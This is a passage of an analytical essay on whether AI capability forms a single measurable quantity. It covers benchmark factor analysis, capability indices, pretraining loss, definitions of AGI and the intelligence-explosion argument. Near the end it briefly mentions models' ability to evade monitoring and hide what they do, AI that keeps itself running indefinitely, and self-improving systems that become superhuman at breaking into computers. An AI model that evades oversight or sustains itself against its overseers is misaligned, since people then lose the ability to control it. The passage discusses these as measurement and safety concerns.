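Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. One of the other benchmarks covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from the rest.

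Differences in model size can also make a single factor seem to dominate benchmark scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities and those capabilities affect the scores. This statistical model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, allowing for its complexity, and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the usual methods of forecasting from size.

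The general factor is still real. Making a model larger and training it on more text improves many of its abilities at once, so size is a common cause of the scores. But size, like the electricity supply in the factory example, does not explain how any particular job gets done. A strong factor that comes from size is therefore compatible with Minsky's many mechanisms, and with the separate groups of neurons researchers have found inside language models.

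The benchmarks and the models also influence each other. Krakauer points out that researchers design benchmarks with existing models in mind, and that developers then train their models to do well on those benchmarks. Spearman's pupils may have crammed for their examinations, but AI developers can also redesign their models each year to raise the scores.

AI developers could test whether we are in the deep world or the contingent one more directly than psychologists can. They could train one of two identical copies of a model further on programming alone, then test both on law, medicine and chess. In the deep world, the trained copy should improve at nearly everything. Epoch AI suggests a test that needs no extra training, which is checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with general capability. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they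 cannot be sure what is unusual for it.

### Signs of more than one dimension

Burnell and colleagues, whose work Kearns discusses, applied factor analysis to language models in 2023 and identified three factors. More recent evidence for more than one factor comes from the scores that a single number predicts badly.

After removing the general component from its data, Epoch AI found a second one. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant compared with random data, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on programming, which did not improve its models' advanced mathematics to the same degree. Epoch AI takes the component as weak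 evidence for the contingent world.

Ho and colleagues noticed the same thing in individual results. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among models released from September 2024 on, after developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

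This finding would be important if it were secure, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. With four models, the data can contain at most three components. The largest would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, and a single unusual model could change the result completely. The full table covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58 per cent of it is empty. At one point Krakauer also attributes 28 positive correlations to six benchmarks, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs, and the 28 come from a set of eight. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. A more mundane explanation for the fall is that the best models were by then close to the maximum score on some of these tests, which leaves less variation to correlate.

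The case against a single dimension is much stronger when the sample includes people as well as AI systems. The slope in the index's formula is always positive, so the formula predicts that a more capable test-taker will score higher than a less capable one on every benchmark. A single scale therefore cannot represent two test-takers who each do clearly better than the other at a different task.

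People and AI models are often related in this way. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both pattern-completion puzzles. On the versions made of written symbols, nine people got 43 per cent right on average and GPT-5 got 54 per cent. The same study used a game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and lose marks for opening boxes they should have ruled out. Eleven people who could see a record of their earlier moves scored about 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5, with the same kind of record, scored 0.63 when it received only images. No single value of C can rank GPT-5 above people at the puzzles and below them at the game.

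Lewis (2026) argues plausibly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a common scale works for people because human brains are roughly alike, and that another works for language models because they are also roughly alike. The two scales correlate, but poorly. Lewis adds that the human profile need not be treated as the well-rounded one, since humans have excellent vision but very poor sonar compared with bats.

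One extension of the index therefore gives each test-taker four scores and includes people alongside the models. The four dimensions correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and older question-answering tests. This version predicts missing results much better than a single score does. But only 6 per cent of the table of results is filled, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different dimensions. The dimensions became consistent only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Even then, four runs out of ten placed people differently. The data show fairly clearly that one dimension is too few for people and models together, but not yet how many there are.

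### When the ranking depends on the weights

Changing how much each task counts can reverse the ranking of two AI models, as it did for Barack and Jaegle's specialist. Suppose model A scores 90 on one task and 50 on another, and model B scores 60 and 75. If the tasks count equally, A averages 70 and B averages 67.5, so A ranks higher. If the second task counts double, A averages (90 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 63.3 and B averages (60 + 75 + 75) / 3 = 70, so B ranks higher. A ranks higher only if the first task counts for more than about 45 per cent of the total.

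The Epoch index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the scores, so nobody has to choose weights in this way, but somebody still chooses the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues give the example of a researcher who divides one benchmark into two of similar difficulty. The questions and answers stay the same, but they now have twice as much influence on the result. Adding ten new programming tests would likewise make the general score depend more on programming.

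Something like the reversal between A and B happens with real models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave their 200 symbol puzzles in two formats, one with eight answers to choose from and one in which the model had to write the answer itself:

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 ranked first in written answers and last in the other format. With 200 puzzles, each figure could be off by about seven points, so GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 Fast in written answers might be chance. Claude Sonnet 4's drop is too large to be chance. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers turned off extended reasoning for Grok and Claude, which had been using up their whole output on it. Still, changing how the models answered the same puzzles was enough to change their ranking.

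Scores can vary as much within one model. In the box game, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a text description along with the image, even though the text added no information. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on the easier image version and 0.79 on the harder one. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier version, but its results varied so much between three identical runs that the average is a poor predictor of its next score. Developers have since released stronger models, which may not have these weaknesses.

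An alternative to a single number is a *capability profile*, a list of separate, unaveraged scores for different abilities. A profile would show that GPT-5 can track the boxes well in text but has trouble with pictures, a difference that an average of 0.81 would hide. A profile often does not establish which of two models is better, but this matters little to someone choosing a model for one kind of work.

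Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index, all adjusted to the same scale. A model that scored 155 in general and 160 in mathematics, for example, would do as well on mathematics benchmarks as one might expect from a model with a general score of 160. Each of these indices is still a single number, so the same questions apply within each field, where someone who is good at algebra, for instance, may be bad at geometry.

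### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a ten-point gain on its index from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, we can use the index to say whether progress is speeding up. Lewis denies that the data can support this. Benchmark scores give good evidence that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on assumptions.

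One of these assumptions is the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic function treats a rise from 50 to 73 per cent as one unit of capability, and a rise from 73 to 88 per cent as another. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the scores about equally well, so the scores do not show which is right. On the straight line, the first rise counts for about 1.5 times as much as the second, because it is 23 points rather than 15.

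Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice, because other reasonable curves would show much the same broad trend. The more serious problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons also began to grow 40 per cent faster in October of that year. The two results seem to confirm each other, and they coincide with the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

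However, new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and many tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills the new models had been trained for. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. If the tests moved towards what the newest models do best, capability would appear to accelerate even if it did not. METR's tasks come from several sets joined end to end, and Lewis thinks the later sets separate models more sharply than the earliest one, so both measures may share the distortion. WeirdML, a benchmark that did not change, shows no acceleration.

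Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration in 2024 is still quite plausible. But agreement between the two measures is weaker support for it than it seems. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

The choice of scale matters even more when the question is whether AI progress is steady or explosive. Ho and colleagues found that adding 0.55 units of capability, about one year's progress, multiplies a model's time horizon by about 7.6. The same progress is therefore a straight line on a chart of the index and a steep curve on a chart of time horizons. Nobody can tell which chart shows the true shape of progress without knowing what the true quantity is.

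Lewis shows that it is hard to treat time horizon as that quantity. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of computing, which seems absurd. It follows only that the index and time horizon cannot both be proportional to capability, so the index could still have the wrong scale.

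Lewis suggests that perhaps we should expect less of the phrase "AI capability", which is close to Minsky's advice about "intelligence", or that somebody may produce a theory that does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. The index can rank systems, but like an early thermometer, it doesn't show whether its steps are equal. Physicists eventually found a theory that settled the size of a degree. If Minsky was right that no single principle explains intelligence, AI researchers should not count on finding a similar theory for the index.

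### A single number as a safety limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should compare their models by a different number, called *pretraining loss*. It measures how large a model's errors are in predicting text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better, and *perplexity* is another way of expressing the same measure.

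Pachocki's reason comes close to the single principle that Minsky rejected. Pachocki thinks modern AI's seemingly diverse techniques for specific abilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a program to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, a measure of prediction should track the source of a model's abilities and would not depend on anyone's choice of benchmarks.

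OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on the same text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. Because the test stayed fixed, new benchmarks cannot explain the change.

The change is harder to interpret in terms of capability. Lewis compares prediction error with a person's reaction time. Both are real quantities with a true zero and some connection with general ability, but halving someone's reaction time would not make them twice as intelligent.

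Pachocki wanted developers to use loss and other measurements to set common limits. They would agree not to train models beyond each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss cannot reflect the later training with rewards, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

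The figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the exchange, takes from Kaplan's article show how far the two kinds of number can differ:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 is the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3 have higher capability scores. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same prediction loss but differ by more than 15 points on the capability index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140, so their losses did not reflect most of the improvement.

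These figures suggest that Pachocki's number is not a complete measure, but they are weaker evidence against the idea behind it. Training with rewards may bring out abilities that a model already acquired by learning to predict text, as Pachocki implies with the word "harness". But a regulator or a rival company needs to know what the finished model can do, regardless of how it acquired those abilities.

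Kaplan sees two other problems with a limit on loss. Developers could shift the number by changing the training method or the test format. A limit might also encourage them to put more effort into training with rewards, which could be more dangerous. A number that has tracked progress well for years can therefore stop doing so once companies have a reason to keep it low.

Kaplan proposes tracking several measures at once, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Together they form a short capability profile, which includes a general index along with abilities that the index could miss. Two models with the same overall score might differ greatly in how well they can hide what they are doing, and that difference may matter more than the score when setting a safety limit.

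A general score can also miss danger in a single field. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable within its domain, and Epoch AI's cybersecurity index relies on many benchmarks that its general index leaves out. A model trained only to break into computer systems could rank far below the leading models on the general index and still be better than any of them at breaking in.

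## What the view implies for general intelligence and AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a system must work out for itself. It scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a system that masters it may not be AGI.

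Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes three researchers who disagree about the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. Ben Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. They could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas cares about range, Bach about efficient learning and Goertzel about originality. If intelligence is not one faculty, no hidden fact about Astra will settle their disagreement, and they have to say which abilities they mean.

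### Breadth without a single ingredient

Minsky's view allows for broadly able machines, and he wanted to build one. He thought people were so versatile that they rarely get completely stuck, and he denied only that this versatility comes from one ingredient. A developer who accepts his view can aim for AGI, but should expect it to contain many different methods and to need good ways of choosing among them. Modern training suggests that developers don't have to design those methods by hand.

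On this view, a machine would probably become general gradually and unevenly, because its breadth would come from many mechanisms that need not develop together. It may prove theorems long before it can remember yesterday's conversation, and there need not be any moment at which it becomes AGI. If breadth came from a single faculty, we might expect a system to gain it in every field at about the same time.

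At a 2021 workshop, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do" (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*). He meant choosing well among many rules of thumb when no single one will solve the problem, which is close to what Minsky called resourcefulness. A follower of Minsky could reasonably use "AGI" for a system that is resourceful in this way at most kinds of task, though someone would still have to decide which kinds count.

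### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejects the idea of general intelligence for a different reason. In December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play worse than computers because they cannot hold enough lines of play in memory.

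Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he argued that the brain is general in the way a *Turing machine* is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thinks brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in principle they could learn anything computable. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

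LeCun and three other researchers then made his case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

The fraction is certainly tiny. A picture made of 60 squares, each black or white, can take 2^60 forms, or about 10^18. If someone sorted these pictures into two groups by tossing a coin for each one, there would be no pattern to find, and anyone who wanted to learn the result would have to memorise about 10^18 separate answers. Almost all possible ways of sorting the pictures are like this.

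That is a weak reason to deny that people are general, though, because no physical system could learn such things and nobody has any use for them. We call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every conceivable illness. Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness, since a cheap home computer is also approximately a Turing machine and nobody would call it generally intelligent. We can infer little about what a system can learn in a week from what it could learn with unlimited time and memory.

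Hassabis's remark about the 747 is more persuasive. People have learned to do many things that played no part in their evolution, which is a good reason to call them general in the ordinary sense of the word. LeCun is probably also right that human abilities are only one of many possible sets of abilities, so matching them is a rather arbitrary goal.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that the name of a field's goal affects what people build, and that researchers who think humans are general may aim only to imitate humans. They say a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent and assessable. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They think nobody could assess whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most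 economically valuable work", because the set of tasks keeps growing. They call several other definitions inconsistent, arguing that anything limited to human tasks is not general. That argument depends on reading "general" as "universal", the reading Hassabis objected to.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Researchers then don't have to test every skill separately, but they still have to combine the speeds for different skills, and the method they choose can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A learns chess in one day and plumbing in 100, while system B learns each in ten. A takes 50.5 days on average and B takes 10, so B seems faster. But if we average speeds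 instead of times, A learns about 0.5 skills a day and B learns 0.1, so A seems five times as fast. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks are useful enough to count.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to beat general ones, and conclude that we should not use the same AI to fold proteins and laundry. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports their view. Astra is evidence against it. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports that this one system scored 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer. Such a system could still fit their view if different parts of it specialise, and researchers have found some specialisation among the neurons of language models. This is roughly how Minsky saw the mind, as one broad system containing many specialised parts.

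LeCun and Minsky therefore disagree with different parts of the usual idea of general intelligence. LeCun thinks people can do only a small selection of the possible tasks, while Minsky thought people use many different mechanisms to do whatever they can do. Either claim could be true without the other, since a mind with hundreds of mechanisms might be very versatile and a mind with only one might be very limited.

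LeCun is also more willing than Minsky to say what intelligence is. On the podcast he said it is about predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, and he took physics as his model. Minsky had complained that AI researchers copied physicists by looking for a few simple principles. The 2026 paper is closer to Minsky on this point, because it describes the brain as a system of systems and argues that fast adaptation needs a diversity of models.

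### Lists of abilities

Even if general intelligence has no single source, researchers can list the abilities they care about and measure each one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The framework defines each faculty by what a system can accomplish and leaves open how the system does it, so these are not faculties in the sense that Minsky attacked.

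In this framework, AI systems and people would take the same tests under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of them it outperforms. A system might beat 95 per cent of people at reasoning and only 20 per cent at learning, and the framework does not combine these scores into a total. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, had proposed with Marcus Hutter in 2007 to score the intelligence of every possible agent with a single number.

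Whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on which people it is compared with. A system could easily draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers. Todd (2026) points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than people chosen at random. An earlier DeepMind scheme called a system "competent AGI" if it matched the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" if it reached the 90th percentile of skilled people.

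Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do give a total. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis and which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Each of ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 points:

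| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A system's profile of scores is more informative than its total score. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

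They also compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, and say that an engine's weakest components limit what it can do. But their scoring does not reflect that limit, because it gives 90 per cent to a system with nine perfect abilities and no memory storage, even though an engine with a broken crankshaft produces no power however good its other parts are.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore tried other ways of averaging the ten scores. An ordinary average lets strengths fully offset weaknesses. The *geometric mean*, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, reduces this offsetting, and the *harmonic mean*, which divides n by the sum of 1/score, reduces it further. For scores of 100 and 25, the three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40. For GPT-5, Fourati obtained 58 (rather than 57, because the figures used differ slightly), 16 and 0 per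 cent. Fourati prefers to average the results of a range of such formulas, which gives 24 per cent.

Even the 16 per cent depends on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. A number 100 times smaller would have given about 10 per cent. If GPT-5 had scored 30 per cent for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen by only three points, but its geometric mean would have risen from 16 to about 55 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out more generally that a theory from psychology can fix the list of abilities, but researchers still choose the weights and the rule for combining the scores.

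A total thus brings back the single quantity that the list had split up. A profile of separate scores avoids this, but its entries can be suitcase words too. "Memory", one of Minsky's examples, appears on both lists. GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for visual processing is itself the sum of 2 out of 4 for perceiving images, 2 out of 3 for generating them, and 0 for both reasoning about them and scanning them.

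The two lists also differ a good deal, although they came out within six months of each other. Only Hendrycks and colleagues count speed, mathematics, and reading and writing as separate broad abilities, and only Burnell and colleagues count attention, metacognition and social cognition as such. Minsky accepted that different people would draw up different lists of what Joan did, and he would probably have said the same about lists of these abilities.

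This matters little as long as people treat the entries as names for groups of tests. "Long-term memory storage" is a useful label if an engineer learns from it that a model forgets each conversation. It is misleading if someone uses it to explain the forgetting, because saying that the model's faculty of memory is weak explains nothing. Burnell and colleagues risk encouraging this mistake when they call their faculties building blocks of human cognition, since a list of what people can do need not match the parts that let them do it.

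### Generality in place of intelligence

Another proposal is to stop measuring intelligence and measure *generality*, or how well a system does across many tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence:

- Generality: developers should build systems that can do many tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent the abilities that matter.
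- Realism: success at the tasks comes from an underlying property, intelligence.

They keep only the first, and define a model's generality as its expected score on a task from its environment:

E(M) = Σ Q(t) × f(M, t), summing over every task t

Here f(M, t) is model M's score at task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability that the task comes up.

Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three games and succeeds. The second trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three games and fails because the games make incompatible demands. The story shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in athletic intelligence, but it doesn't rule out athletic intelligence, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that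 the games conflict.

The proposal suits Minsky's view, since it lets researchers call a system broad without attributing its breadth to a single faculty. Dhar and colleagues also doubt that success at puzzles designed to test intelligence carries over to ordinary work. They found that models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not match their results on LMArena, which measures which answers people prefer. That is a good reason to be cautious about those tests, but larger comparisons have found that most benchmarks rank models similarly.

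But their measure is again a single number, and it depends on Q just as Legg and Hutter's depends on its weights. Dhar and colleagues recognise that two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. They therefore also plot a model's success against task difficulty, measure the spread S of that curve, and take 1/S as the model's generality. For a model that succeeds at every task up to difficulty H and at none beyond it, S² is H³/12. Generality is then about 3.5 if H is 1, and about 0.11 if H is 10. The second model can do everything the first can do and much more, yet it counts as far less general.

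Researchers could probably repair the formula by measuring only how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. But that would show how predictable a model is, so they would need a separate number for how much it can do. "Generality" is a clearer word than "intelligence", but anyone who uses it still has to choose the tasks.

### Naming the task

The simplest course is to name the ability in question, as *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* recommends. The title refers to a party game in which players describe a thing without using the obvious words. Two people who disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it can stop arguing once, instead of "sound", one says "vibrations in the air" and the other "an experience in a brain".

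The essay's own replacement for "intelligence", "efficient cross-domain optimization", is less successful. It means how well a system achieves its goals in many environments, divided by the resources it uses. Dividing by resources makes sense, because a person who is given ten billion dollars can achieve more without becoming more intelligent. But the phrase covers as many different abilities as "intelligence" does, and anyone who uses it still has to assume that they add up to one quantity.

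Hendrycks and colleagues offer more specific names alongside AGI. They distinguish AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, AI that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, AI that can keep itself running indefinitely, and AI that can do all the work of AI research without people. Each could arrive before or after AGI. These descriptions would be much easier to use in a safety rule than "AGI". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI used the vague term when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019, saying the money would support it in building AGI.

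The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that vague words also lead to bad forecasts. He called "learning" a suitcase word, since learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune or learning one's way around a city. When people hear that a machine has learned something, Brooks argued, they imagine that it learned as a person would. They then expect it to have the other abilities a person would have picked up along the way, so their forecasts are too optimistic.

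At the 2021 workshop, Mitchell similarly warned against "wishful mnemonics", such as saying that a program *reads* when it extracts information from a text, and against assuming that progress at any narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. For example, a person who passes a law exam can usually learn to interview a client and notice when the client is hiding something. If we say that a program which passes the exam "knows law", we can easily forget that nobody has tested it on those other skills.

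These are good reasons to distrust an inference, but they do not show that progress will be slow. Suitcase words can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Minsky doubted that neural networks alone would ever develop much "cleverness", a word at least as vague as "intelligence". If he had named a task, such as writing a working program from a description, readers could have seen much more easily when the forecast failed.

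### The intelligence explosion

The argument for an *intelligence explosion* seems to depend more than any other argument on intelligence being a single quantity. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

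In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in steps. The first is AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The third is AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Each step follows fairly soon after the last unless something, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents it. Chalmers acknowledges that this version assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare how much of it different systems have.

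The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked that assumption in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He complained that people picture intelligence as if it were loudness, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses near the loud end and superhuman AI beyond them. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla on such a scale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly cited Minsky's society of mind and concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also thought engineers always face trade-offs, so no one system would do everything better than people. He predicted something like the Cambrian explosion, in which many new kinds of animal appeared, rather than a nuclear explosion.

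Intelligence has many dimensions, as Kelly says, but "smarter than humans" can still be meaningful. A machine that beat people at every ability would rank above them however we weighted the abilities. Good's definition describes such a machine, because it refers to *all* intellectual activities. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), also describes Kelly's essay as unconvincing.

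Kelly could still be right that nobody will build such a machine, but that is a forecast about engineering, and some of his evidence is now out of date. In 2017 he found no sign that AI performance was growing exponentially on any measure. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has since grown roughly exponentially, though other measures of the same progress look closer to linear.

Chalmers restated the argument for an intelligence explosion without a measure of intelligence. His version relies on a *self-amplifying* capacity, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. People must be able to create a system that has more of this capacity than they do, and the other capacities we care about must rise along with it. In his example, if better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, and various kinds of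 reasoning improve as programming does, then all of these abilities will explode together.

Whether programming ability would explode does not depend on how many dimensions intelligence has. Suppose each generation of programs is 10 per cent better at programming than the one that wrote it. After 25 generations, programming ability will have grown almost elevenfold. But if each gain is only half as large as the last (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), programming ability will level off about 21 per cent above where it began. The outcome depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

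Minsky's picture suggests that AI research is itself a collection of different activities, and this seems a stronger objection than Kelly's point about dimensions. Suppose half of a project's time goes on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the whole project would go only about twice as fast. Kelly similarly argues that no amount of thought could reveal how cells age without experiments on living things. The objection is still a reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion rather than none, because better programs might also find ways to use fewer experiments.

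The weakest part of the restated argument is the assumption that other capacities will improve too. AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but that may be partly because developers work on all of them. A self-improving system might concentrate on programming and leave its vision or its understanding of people largely unchanged.

Kelly's objection therefore applies to anyone who reasons that AI beats people at many tasks, so it is smarter than people, so it must be better at designing AI. An argument that starts from evidence that AI is getting better at designing AI avoids the objection. The resulting intelligence explosion might be narrow but could still be dangerous, since a system that was superhuman at programming and little else might also be superhuman at breaking into computers.
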